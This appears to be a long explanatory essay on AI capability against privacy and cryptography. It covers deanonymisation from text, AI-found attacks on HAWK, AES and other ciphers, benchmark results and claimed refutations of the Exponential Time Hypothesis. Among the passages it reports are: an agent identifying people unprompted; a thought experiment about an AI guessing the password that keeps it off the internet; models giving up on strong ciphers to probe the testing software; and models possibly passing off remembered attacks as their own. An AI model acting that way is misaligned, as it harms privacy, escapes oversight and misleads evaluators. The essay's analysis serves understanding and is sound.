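People who have revealed more are much easier to identify. The same researchers split each film fan's Reddit posts into two profiles and tried to match them using only opinions about films. They succeeded for 3.1 percent of people who had mentioned one film in both profiles, and for 48.1 percent of those with ten or more films in common.

Some models can name the author of a single text without web access or a list of candidates. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55 percent of about 15,000 reviews written for a 2020 machine learning conference. The conference had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. The model also found the username behind 69 percent of comments by very active Reddit users. 一水 (2026) reports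 in *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* that models differed widely on the reviews, and that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named only 5.4 percent of the reviewers.

A short text can be enough to identify its author. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 identified the journalist Kelsey Piper as the author of unpublished 150-word passages. The model could not identify people who had published nothing under their own names.

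Desai and colleagues measured the same limit in identifying writers from their text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of 92 percent of stories by writers it rated as very familiar, and of fewer than two percent of texts by people it rated as completely unfamiliar. Extra reasoning helped with writers between these extremes. For Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8 percent at low effort to 38 percent at maximum effort, while for very familiar ones it barely changed. More computation can thus help a model use a faint association, but a model that has never seen a person's writing has nothing to compare the text with.

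Removing names from a text leaves most of the other clues in place. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people. The best agents with web search identified 47 to 48 percent of the subjects, and three open-weight models identified 15 to 28 percent without search. Wen and Li then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews whose subjects agents could identify. At least one agent still identified the subject in 85.3 percent of them. Replacing the revealing details with plausible false ones worked better, halving the average accuracy, though some agents dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors.

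An agent may identify someone without being asked to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Claude 4.5 linked anonymised records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases while working on a harmless task. GPT-5 did so in 19 of 20 cases when explicitly asked to.

### Guessing a password from a chat log

A computational physicist proposed a harder test in an online debate about what a superintelligence could do. An employee of an AI company chats with a new AI system for a week. The employee has also set the password that keeps the system off the internet, which is at most ten characters long. The test is whether the system could guess the password on its first try, given only the chat log and a month of computing.

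The physicist thought not. He put the number of possible passwords at about 10¹⁴ (with upper- and lower-case letters and digits it is nearer 10¹⁸) and agreed that the AI could do far better than chance. It could learn from leaked passwords that some are common, and from the chat that the employee is a native English speaker. After that, each clue would help less. A curt reply might mean that the employee is grumpy, or only that their boss had shouted that morning, so the AI would have to model the employee's brain and everything acting on it. His clearest example was a password based on the name of his first cat. Strangers had named the cat before his parents adopted it, so nothing he typed would be likely to reveal their taste in names.

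Critics replied that the claim depended mostly on the words "using my chatlog alone". They argued that a real adversary would look for a bug in the lock or another way around it, and that proving one route infeasible doesn't rule out the others. The physicist answered that some tasks are impossible, and that anyone who thinks a cleverer method exists should have to describe it. Another participant recalled trying to guess about ten passwords in a lifetime and getting two right on the first try, but acknowledged that selection effects may have inflated this record.

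If the password is a random string, the physicist is right even without his argument about brains, because the chat contains no information about the string. The critics would be right only if someone could find another copy of the string or a flaw in the device.

Whether an AI can guess a password that an employee made up depends on how many tries it gets and how many people it can target. PassLLM's results suggest that a first guess has a modest chance of being right. If that chance were one in 1,000, an AI with chat logs from 5,000 employees would have a 99 percent chance of getting at least one password right with one guess per employee. If it had stolen hashes to test against, it could make billions of guesses at each password.

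The obstacle to recovering the cat's name is that the chat log lacks the information, which a faster computer wouldn't supply. The physicist was wrong to present the task as too much computation. But the name has little min-entropy, because many cats share a few popular names, and a caption under an old family photograph could reveal it and reduce the min-entropy to zero. The critics are therefore right about the name once the AI can look beyond the chat, unless nobody ever recorded it and everyone who knew it has forgotten.

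### Thoughts, plans and past actions

Most of what people want to keep private is easier to guess than a cryptographic key, much as a cat's name is. Whether a company will bid for a rival is a yes-or-no question, so the answer has at most one bit of min-entropy, and less for anyone who knows where the company's lawyers have been travelling. A person's job, her budget and the distance she could cover in a day all limit what she could have done last Tuesday.

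An observer who infers such things often has nothing like a hash to check her guesses against. She may stay 80 percent sure of a plan until someone acts on it. This uncertainty partly protects the planner, but it comes from missing information, so each new record can reduce it.

If someone writes down a whole plan and encrypts the file with a random key, hardness assumptions support the claim that nobody can read the plan from the ciphertext. But an observer might still work out the plan from the person's bank payments, letters and meetings. Hardness assumptions don't rule this out, because thoughts, plans and past actions rarely resemble uniformly random strings.

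## Attacks on ciphers and signatures found by AI

An attacker who has only a ciphertext made with a random key needs a weakness in the cipher itself. People found many such weaknesses before AI could help, and that record gives a rough idea of how often respected designs fail.

### Breaks before AI

In 1977 the inventors of RSA encrypted a message using a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129, and challenged readers of *Scientific American* to decrypt it. Rivest estimated that factoring a number about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored it in 1994, after eight months of work on some 1,600 computers. Faster machines explain only part of the difference. The volunteers also used the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance devised in 1981, and Rivest's estimate had been far too high. A formula in the 1978 RSA paper gives about 20,000 years at a million steps per second.

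SIKE, a public-key scheme designed to resist quantum computers, failed more suddenly. It had reached the fourth round of a NIST selection process when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack in 2022. Anthropic recalls that the attack broke SIKE completely in an hour on a laptop.

AES, by contrast, has resisted attack since NIST adopted it in 2001. Nasr and Carlini note in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* that the best attacks on the full cipher with a single unknown key still reduce the work of trying every key by only about two bits, a factor of about four.

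Most designs get much less attention than AES. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) collects 182 losing candidates from four NIST competitions. Cryptographers had already published practical attacks on 47 of them, about a quarter, although professionals had proposed each one believing it was secure. All of the 47 except SIKE had dropped out in the first or second round, so the competitions usually caught weak designs early.

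### A missing symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, in which the owner of a private key signs messages and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. As in public-key encryption, the public key determines a working private key. NIST was considering HAWK as a standard meant to resist quantum computers. According to The Hacker News (2026), it was the only lattice-based scheme among the nine candidates that advanced to the third round in May 2026.

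A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK uses the simplest grid, the points with whole-number coordinates, but describes it in a way that makes it hard to recognize. In two dimensions, the private key might be the arrows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Adding and subtracting copies of these arrows can reach every point of the grid. The public key gives only their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and their inner product, 3, which together with the lengths fixes the angle between them.

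An attacker who sees these three numbers doesn't know which way the arrows point, but she can look for combinations of them with length 1. The first arrow minus the second has squared length 5 − 2 × 3 + 2 = 1. Twice the second minus the first also has length 1. These two short arrows are the sides of the grid's squares, and she can use them to build a working private key. In the 1,024 dimensions of HAWK-512, the smaller of the two proposed versions, every known way to find the short arrows takes exponential time.

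HAWK packs its coordinates into polynomials in a symbol ζ that obeys the rule ζⁿ = −1, where *n* is 512 for HAWK-512. Because *n* is even, −ζ obeys the same rule. Anyone can therefore replace ζ by −ζ throughout a calculation, which reverses the sign of every odd-numbered coefficient, and all the sums and products will still be correct. Earlier attacks had relied on a different symmetry, complex conjugation, which replaces ζ by 1/ζ. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, used the sign change instead. Their attack has three steps:

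1. Write *B* for the private key and τ(*B*) for the private key after the sign change. The quantity *V* = *B*⁻¹τ(*B*) describes how much the change alters the key. The attacker can't calculate *V* directly, because she doesn't know *B*. But *V* satisfies linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key, and the whole-number solutions of those equations form a new lattice with half as many dimensions as the original.
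2. *V* is one of the shortest arrows in the new lattice. To find it, the attacker needs to search for shortest arrows in only *n*/2 + 1 dimensions at a time.
3. Once she has *V*, methods that other researchers had already published turn it into a working private key.

| Version | Dimensions searched, earlier attack | Dimensions searched, new attack | Total cost, earlier attack | Total cost, new attack |
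|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 | 129 | – | a few hours on one server |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

The figures in the last two rows are numbers of logic gates. HAWK-256 is a weakened version of HAWK that the designers offered as a target, and Straznickas and Weis recovered the private keys for two of its public keys. Anthropic puts the expected work of breaking it at 2⁶⁴ before the new attack and 2³⁸ after. The paper's figures, which come from a simple formula for a single search, are 2⁶² and 2³⁸.

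Anthropic also says the attack cuts HAWK's key strength in half. The proven figures fall by less, from 150 bits to 108 and from 288 to 182. A less cautious estimate in the paper, which follows the HAWK designers' own method, gives close to half, at about 81 and 147 bits. The attack takes exponential time under both estimates, so doubling the key size would restore the original security. For HAWK-512, 81 bits would be an uncomfortably small margin, but the estimate does not count memory access, which could make a real attack harder.

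### How much of the HAWK attack was new

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher directing it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly advised it on matters such as keeping track of ideas. Two copies of the model worked on the decisive idea. One dropped it too early, but the other found a way to use it, and they exchanged messages until both concluded that the attack worked.

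HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years, but other researchers had come close to breaking it. *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* (van Gent and Pulles, 2025) proved that anyone who knew a suitable symmetry of the lattice could halve the number of security bits. Van Gent and Pulles did not know how to find such a symmetry from the public key, but the model found a way. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, had published the search method for the second step in 2023.

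In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, van Gent says that only one modest step had been missing, and Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks came very close. A person reached similar results later the same week. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) describes a different attack. If four unproved assumptions about numbers are true, it would run in polynomial time, which would be a far more serious break.

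The designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026). Larger keys would have made HAWK secure again but too inefficient to compete, and Ducas said the team had gone "one step too far" in pursuing efficiency. The attack does not transfer to Falcon, a related scheme. *Beyond LWE* (2026) explains that the attack exploits HAWK's algebraic structure and does not solve the general problem of recognising a disguised lattice, which remains hard as far as anyone knows.

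### One fewer guess for seven-round AES

AES-128 applies ten rounds of lookups in a fixed table, mixing, and XORs with key material. Researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much security margin the full cipher has. Anthropic's second result concerns a seven-round version.

The attacker prepares 256 messages that differ in only one byte after the first round. Over the next four rounds, AES turns that byte's 256 values into another sequence of 256 values, and it can produce only a tiny fraction of all conceivable sequences. The attacker stores the possible ones in a table. She then guesses some key bytes from the outer rounds, partially decrypts the ciphertexts, and rejects the guess if the resulting sequence isn't in the table.

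In 2010 Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir found a way to skip one of the guesses. One unknown key byte affects only the order of the sequence, so they compared the values without regard to order. Mythos Preview found a way to skip a second. This byte acts through the fixed table, which the designers of AES built from a formula. The formula takes the reciprocal of a byte, in a special arithmetic with 256 numbers, and then applies a linear map and adds a constant. Comparing pairs of ciphertexts cancels the key byte but leaves another unknown byte, *s*. Each value *g* that the attacker can compute is then related to a stored value *d* by

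*g* = *s*²/*d* + *s*.

Subtracting one such value from another removes the added *s*, and dividing one difference by another removes *s*². The result no longer depends on anything unknown, so the attacker can look it up without guessing. The stored and computed values come in different orders, so the actual method, which the model named a Möbius Bridge, combines all the differences into totals that don't depend on order.

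Skipping a byte reduces the number of guesses by a factor of 256. Calculating the totals in the obvious way would take enough extra computation to cancel that saving, but the model also found shortcuts for this step. Nasr and Carlini estimate that the full attack takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 encryptions, depending on how one counts, which makes it 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack, at 2^99.

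As in the earlier attack, an attacker must get the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. A device that encrypted a trillion messages per second would need over a trillion years. If the attacker balances time, data and memory to minimize the largest of the three, the new method reduces that maximum only from 2⁹⁹ to 2^96.3.

### What an attack on fewer rounds shows

AES becomes much harder to attack with each added round. According to Fluri and colleagues, the best known attacks take about 2¹⁶ steps on five rounds and 2⁴⁰ on six. The best known attack on seven rounds took 2⁹⁹ steps until July. A method that works on seven rounds usually fails on eight or more, because each extra round requires the attacker to guess many more key bytes. The attacker also cannot repeat the new trick to skip a third byte because, as Nasr and Carlini explain, every other unknown byte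 passes through a mixing step that destroys the simple relation between *g* and *d*.

The July result leaves the full cipher about as strong as it was. An attack that reached an eighth or ninth round with similar resources would be much more worrying, because it would reduce the cipher's security margin. Anthropic also reported preliminary attacks on two other ciphers, and these improved on earlier work by much more than the July result did.

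| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 2¹⁰⁵ messages, 2⁹⁹ work | 2¹⁰⁵ messages, 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 work |
| LEA | 13 of 24 | 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, 2⁸⁶ work | fewer than 2³⁰ messages, under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | over 2⁷⁰ pairs of messages, 2⁹⁰ decryptions | practical key recovery |

LEA is an international standard cipher for small devices. The new attack makes a theoretical break of 13 rounds practical, but the full cipher is still protected by 11 more rounds. As of July, Anthropic had not yet worked out how far the method extends or why some keys are harder to recover than others. Anthropic also reported gains of less than a factor of ten in attacks on the Salsa20 cipher and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1.

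The size of the LEA improvement suggests that published attacks on less studied ciphers are a poor guide to what is possible. Researchers have worked on seven-round AES for many years, and the model improved their best attack by a factor of hundreds. For 13-round LEA, it reduced the number of messages needed by a factor of more than 2⁶⁸. Designers choose a cipher's number of rounds partly based on the best known attacks, so a cipher that few people have tried to break may have a smaller security margin than its designers intended.

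### Testing models on 191 schemes

The attacks on HAWK and AES are individual successes, chosen for publication. CryptanalysisBench, built by Fluri and colleagues, gives a broader picture and includes failures. It has 191 tasks, each based on a real cipher, hash function or public-key scheme. Practical attacks already existed for 49 of them. The researchers found no published practical attack for the other 142, except for four schemes whose known attacks were too slow for the test. For these 142, they also added weakened versions with shorter keys or fewer rounds.

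The model gets the scheme's source code and documentation and has two hours to write a program that wins a formal game, for example by recovering a key or forging a message. A separate program holds the secrets and responds only to queries the game permits. The researchers verify an attack by running the model's program again with fresh secrets, so they don't have to judge whether the model's explanation is convincing. In games with two possible answers, the program must win at least 17 out of 20 times, which random guessing would achieve about once in 800 attempts.

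| Model | Schemes with known attacks, broken (of 49) | Other schemes, broken in at least one version (of 142) | Other schemes, broken at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 12 |

Three of the researchers work for Anthropic, whose model ranked first, but the verification method makes favouritism difficult. The team could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because those models' safeguards blocked the work.

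Together, the models broke 14 of the 142 schemes at full strength. Ten of these attacks exploited programming errors in the submitted code, and two exploited gaps in the written specification. The other two exploited design flaws that Fluri and colleagues believe were previously unknown.

The first was in SpoC, which encrypts and authenticates data on small devices. SpoC normally scrambles its starting state, which contains the key, before using it. One version skips that step when both the message and the accompanying data are empty. An attacker who requests two encryptions, including one of an empty message, learns the full internal state after a single scrambling and can run the scrambling backwards to get the 128-bit key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found this attack independently.

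The second was in KINDI, a public-key scheme that was supposed to remain secure even if an attacker could submit ciphertexts to the owner's device and watch how it reacted. Most such schemes guard against this by encrypting the decrypted result again and comparing it with the submitted ciphertext. KINDI's designers left out this check to save time and published a proof that it was unnecessary. They argued that only one ciphertext could lead to any given result. Mythos 5 found that slightly altered ciphertexts could lead to the same result, and used the device's reactions to recover the private key. Because the proof was wrong, KINDI's security did not follow from its hardness assumption, even if that assumption was true.

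More time helped the models finish attacks they had already worked out. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 schemes with known attacks, including SIKE, which took it 8.9 hours. It also succeeded on 57 versions of other schemes where it had failed in the two-hour runs. In about 49 of those cases, it had already found the weakness during the shorter run. Most of the additional breaks of full-strength versions again came from faulty code.

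### Recalling an attack or working it out

A model that breaks a scheme may be reproducing a published attack. The talk *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) points out that developers train models on the entire main archive of cryptographic papers. Fluri and colleagues found no sign that the models had searched the web for attacks, but a model doesn't need to search for an attack it learned in training. In its notes on one scheme, Mythos 5 wrote that "known attacks exist" and that it had to work from first principles anyway. Such a model might mistake a remembered attack for its own discovery and present it as one.

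The researchers therefore included AIMer, a signature scheme whose main weakness became public in May 2026, after the stated training cutoff of every tested model. The attack applies when someone uses the same secret with several different public settings. Each setting gives the attacker more equations, so the attack is harder with fewer settings. The published attack needs only 11 settings and takes about 33 hours with that many.

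Four of the six models tested recovered the secret at one or more of the easier levels. Mythos 5 and the older Opus 4.7 recovered it with 25 settings by cancelling terms between pairs of equations in a way that does not appear in the published paper. No model succeeded with 15 or 11 settings, and none found the paper's central method, even at levels where it would have needed the least computation. These results are good evidence that models can work out attacks for themselves. They also show a limit, at least within two hours, because the models found and improved an elementary method but not the deeper one.

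The tests also suggest rapid progress. *AICrypto* (2025) tested 17 models a year earlier and found that the best matched or surpassed human experts at recalling facts and exploiting simple weaknesses, but struggled with deep mathematical reasoning and attacks with many steps. In the newer benchmark, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 broke nine of the 49 schemes with known attacks, Opus 4.6 broke 30 and Mythos 5 broke 42.

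### MiniMax's claims

On 20 November 2026 the Chinese AI company MiniMax said that an unreleased model had gone further on the same benchmark by finding the first practical collisions for Waterfall-256, a hash function from an earlier NIST competition. A collision is a pair of different messages with the same hash, which an attacker can use to substitute one document for another. The company said its model found collisions in 0.045 seconds on a single processor core.

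MiniMax also claimed key-recovery attacks on ROLLO-I, a public-key candidate that reached the second round of its competition, and an attack on the related scheme LOCKER. On LOCKER, the model reportedly reduced a 42-petabyte table to 58 megabytes and recovered the shared secret in two seconds. MiniMax said it first repaired errors in the submitted code so that the model had to attack the underlying problem.

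If these claims are correct, AI systems improved considerably within four months. The models that Fluri and colleagues tested had beaten LOCKER and the hash function Blender only through programming errors, whereas MiniMax says the designs themselves have been broken. The company also claims to have solved dozens of previously unsolved instances in public challenges based on the hard problems behind public-key cryptography.

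These claims all come from MiniMax and concern a model that outsiders can't use. They are easy to check in principle, because anyone can hash two messages and see whether the results match. None of the named NIST schemes won its competition, so the claims would not expose data protected by current standards even if they were all correct.

### Three judgements by Matthew Green

Matthew Green, the cryptographer Willison quoted as hoping that some problems will survive AI attack, drew three main lessons from the July results. He thought the model had applied known tools more thoroughly than people had, that symmetric ciphers would hold up better than public-key schemes, and that checking claimed attacks had become the bottleneck.

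The HAWK attack strongly supports the first judgement, since most of its parts had already been published. The AIMer test also supports it. Ducas similarly says that the last step is often easier because the goal is already visible, and that finding the right direction is harder. But a thorough search with known tools can do great damage, because cryptographers rarely have time to try every combination. By early December, AI had also produced results against general hardness assumptions, with a quantum algorithm against structured lattices and the claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These are harder to describe as the last step of somebody else's attack.

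Green's view has held for the most important symmetric ciphers. By early December, no one had published a practical AI-found attack on full AES. But SpoC is also symmetric, as are the hash functions that MiniMax says its model broke. How much scrutiny a design has had may predict its survival better than whether it is symmetric. Structure matters too, since the gain against AES came from the one component with a neat algebraic formula.

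The models' failures against strong ciphers are also weaker evidence of security than they seem, because the models often barely tried to break them. When Anthropic's researchers first asked Claude to improve on the best attacks on AES, it said there was nothing easy to find and suggested a different target. It made progress only after they repeatedly told it to look for something new. In CryptanalysisBench, most models facing a full-strength scheme concluded it was secure and spent the remaining time looking for faults in the testing software.

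Green's point about verification applies mainly to attacks that need too much computation to run. Anyone can test the HAWK attack on a fresh key, because Straznickas and Weis released their code. Anthropic could also check its LEA attack by recovering randomly chosen keys, but in July it had not yet published the full results. Mythos Preview found the AES attack in about a week, and two researchers took nearly a month to check it. They proved part of it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and ran the whole attack on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) reports that the researchers recovered all 50 planted keys on full-size seven-round AES, but skipped the two parts that no computer could complete. Anthropic (2026) published a rewritten record of the model's reasoning, which summarises the programs and their outputs and so can't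 replace these checks.

Crediting earlier work also takes time. Straznickas and Weis say that AI assistance makes it harder, and they thank the HAWK team for helping.

Slow verification delays published research much more than it would delay a criminal or an intelligence agency. An attacker who wants to read a particular message does not need to prove that her method is new or that it works for every key. She can run it on the ciphertext and see whether readable text comes out.

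## AI results against general hardness assumptions

The attacks on HAWK and AES each affected one design, but a faster algorithm for a general problem could weaken every scheme that relies on that problem being hard. In October and November 2026, AI systems produced two such algorithms, one for logic formulas and one for lattices. Nobody can test either by decrypting a message, because both are *galactic*, meaning they beat older methods only at problem sizes far beyond any in use.

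### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Solving a 3-SAT formula with *n* variables by trying every assignment of true and false takes 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had reduced this to about 1.31ⁿ, or 2 to the power 0.39*n*, but each improvement only lowered the number multiplying *n* in the exponent.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, states that there is a constant δ > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with *n* variables in time *O*(2^(δ*n*)). An algorithm that took 2^(*n*/1000) steps would be a major breakthrough but wouldn't refute ETH, because a refutation needs an exponent that eventually falls below every fixed fraction of *n*.

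On 26 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found such an algorithm. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, give its running time as

2 to the power *O*(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*),

which improves to 2 to the power *O*(*n*/√log *n*) if the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of *n*. The *O* hides a constant factor in the exponent. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the algorithm counts the satisfying assignments exactly, for clauses of any fixed width, and needs only a polynomial amount of memory. That is more than a refutation requires, since anyone who knows the count also knows whether it is zero.

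### How the algorithm counts

Counting a formula's solutions is easier when the formula splits into independent parts. If 100 variables fall into two groups of 50 and no clause contains variables from both groups, a computer can count the solutions for each group and multiply the two counts. This takes about 2⁵¹ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas don't split this way because their clauses connect all the variables.

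One of OpenAI's two methods alters the formula until it nearly splits into separate groups. In some clauses, it replaces a variable with a blend of variables, in proportions set by a number *T*. Setting *T* = 0 gives the original formula. At certain other values of *T*, clauses stop depending on particular variables, which cuts links between groups. The count is a polynomial in *T*, so the algorithm can calculate it at those values and extrapolate back to *T* = 0.

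Dias and Lima illustrate this with two clauses, "*x₁* or *x₂*" and "*x₂* or *x₃*". Five of the eight possible assignments satisfy both, but the clauses share *x₂*, so the formula doesn't split. With true written as 1 and false as 0, replacing *x₂* in the second clause with (1 − *T*)*x₂* + *Tx₃* changes the count to 5 − 2*T*. At *T* = 1 the second clause becomes "*x₃* or *x₃*", which doesn't contain *x₂*. The first clause then has three solutions and the second has one, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3. Following the line back to *T* = 0 with its slope of −2 gives the original count of 5.

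Large formulas never split completely, so the groups have to share summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true, and the algorithm must repeat its count for every combination of summary values. It also needs slopes, slopes of slopes and so on, which quickly require much more computation. OpenAI's construction keeps the total computation below 2ⁿ, but the saving grows extremely slowly with *n*. A second method in an appendix combines tables of numbers along a network and gives the slightly better running times above.

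### What Lean and the reviewers have checked

Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the model found the proof on 16 October and that OpenAI had checked it in Lean by the next day. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker running-time bound than the paper does, but that this bound still refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH).

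Anthropic published its own refutation, also with Lean files, within hours of OpenAI's announcement. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), the company says an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm without human input, on the same day as OpenAI's model. The algorithm's running time has the same form as that of OpenAI's, but its method differs.

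Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the paper's claim in English. If the formal definition of running time left out some of the work, for example, the theorem could be correct and still imply nothing about ETH. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien told Tamindir's sources that he expected OpenAI's proof to hold up, but that people still had to compare the formal statement with the English one. This takes much less work than reading a whole proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that OpenAI's August release, "Ten advances", came with a list of 12 formal statements, so a reader could check those instead of 249 pages.

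Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT lead an independent group examining OpenAI's proof. They wrote that nobody should take their participation as certification, and they asked OpenAI for all its raw data. The company agreed to publish the data and to pay for a conference. OpenAI's own advisory panel recommended against choosing particular people to see results first, because this gives unequal access and lets a company benefit from the reviewers' reputations. In early December, *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a short item that the reader kjfriedo submitted to a Czech technology site, still described both refutations as under independent review.

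ETH is probably false. Two disproofs using different methods have each passed a check in Lean. If both are wrong, the most likely reason is that the formal statement in each doesn't match the English one. Williams had long doubted the hypothesis and felt vindicated, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*. Impagliazzo was uneasy, and said he would have preferred a person to find the proof and explain the reasoning.

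### Why P may still differ from NP

The new algorithms don't prove that P = NP, because their running time of 2^(*n*/√log *n*) grows much faster than any polynomial. They also don't refute an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which says that for every fixed ε between 0 and 1, no deterministic algorithm solves satisfiability in time 2^(*L*^(1−ε)), where *L* is the length of the formula. A running time of 2^(*L*^0.99) would refute it, but *Running-Time Lower Bounds* (2026) notes that the new algorithms don't reduce the exponent by any fixed power of *L*. The title of another paper, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), presents the older hypothesis as the successor to ETH.

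Twyman reports in *Another AI Breakthrough* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks P probably still doesn't equal NP, while Williams thinks the result should lead computer scientists to give more weight to the possibility that it does. These views are compatible. The algorithm is nowhere near polynomial time, but specialists had believed ETH because many people had looked for a fast algorithm and failed, which is also a reason to believe P ≠ NP.

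Faster algorithms can also help prove that other problems are hard. Williams showed earlier that improving on exhaustive search implies limits on what small circuits can compute, and *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) derives such limits from the new kind of counting. They usually concern the worst case, so they don't support the security of a cipher.

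### AES as a formula

ETH is about the hardest formulas as *n* grows without limit, but a cipher needs typical instances to be hard at one particular size. A one-way function only has to resist inversion in polynomial time, and the new algorithms take longer than that.

AES shows that the refutation changes little for problems of realistic size. A satisfiability formula for finding an AES key needs roughly one variable for each logic gate. Kotukh estimates that testing an AES-128 key takes about 2¹⁵ gates, so the formula would have around 33,000 variables. Each gate needs only a few clauses, so the faster of OpenAI's two bounds applies. Dias and Lima note that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, which makes √log *n* about 3.2 here. If the hidden constant were 1, the algorithm would take about 2^10,000 steps, compared with 2¹²⁸ for trying every key.

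The algorithm does so badly because its saving applies to all 33,000 variables, while only the 128 key bits are unknown. Given a guess at the key, running the cipher determines the rest. To beat exhaustive search, the algorithm would have to divide its exponent by more than 256, the number of variables per key bit. For a larger cipher with the same ratio, √log *n* reaches 256 only when *n* has more than 28,000 digits.

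*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar obstacle outside cryptography. Some network problems require a connected solution, and the natural way to write this as a formula uses about *n* log *n* variables for a network with *n* points. The extra log *n* factor is larger than the saving, so the refutation of ETH gives no subexponential algorithm for these problems.

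The hidden constant is also far from 1. Dias and Lima traced it through OpenAI's appendix and found that, for formulas like this one, the proof guarantees no gain over trying every assignment unless the total number of variables and clauses is itself more than a billion binary digits long. On the AES formula, the method would try all of the roughly 2^33,000 assignments. OpenAI said in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results* that practical improvements would take "significant further research". Williams asked early on whether the result affected encryption, and according to Tamindir, OpenAI had checked and was reasonably confident that it broke nothing.

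### Elliptic curves

Other problems in cryptography are easier to write with few variables, and researchers soon used the refutation against one of them. In elliptic-curve cryptography, which is common in web traffic and digital signatures, the private key is a number, and the public key is the result of adding a fixed point on a curve to itself that many times, using a special rule for addition. Recovering the private key from the public key is the *discrete logarithm problem*. For P-256, a widely used curve with 256-bit numbers, the best general method on ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ operations.

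At the end of October, Akshima, Eike Kiltz and others in Bochum published a preprint with an algorithm whose expected running time is 2 to the power *O*(*b*/(log *b*)^¼) for *b*-bit numbers. According to kjfriedo, a team at Zhejiang University then claimed a version that makes no random choices and depends on a construction OpenAI hasn't yet described. Neither paper has been peer reviewed or estimates how much computation an attack on P-256 would take, and nobody has publicly recovered a key this way.

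P-256 appears to be far too small for the new method to help. With natural logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the formula gives about 2¹⁶⁷ operations at *b* = 256, which is more than the older method needs. The new method would become faster only above about nine million bits, and a larger constant would raise that threshold much further. Shor's algorithm is still the greater danger to P-256, because it takes only polynomial time, though it would need a large quantum computer.

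### Noisy equations with a repeating pattern

Governments and companies are replacing elliptic curves and RSA with schemes meant to resist quantum computers. NIST published two of the main ones in 2024: ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Martin reports that ML-KEM now protects about 70 percent of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare's network.

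Both depend on a problem called *learning with errors*, or LWE. The secret is a list of numbers, and the trace is a set of equations that are each slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is *x* = 3, *y* = 5 and all arithmetic is modulo 17. The expression 4*x* + 7*y* equals 47, which leaves remainder 13, but the published equation adds a small error and gives 14. Another might give 9*x* + 2*y* as 2 when the true remainder is 3. Without the errors, anyone could solve the equations with school algebra. But each step that eliminates an unknown also combines errors, and with hundreds of unknowns the combined error becomes large enough to hide the answer. The problem is equivalent to finding a lattice point close to a given point.

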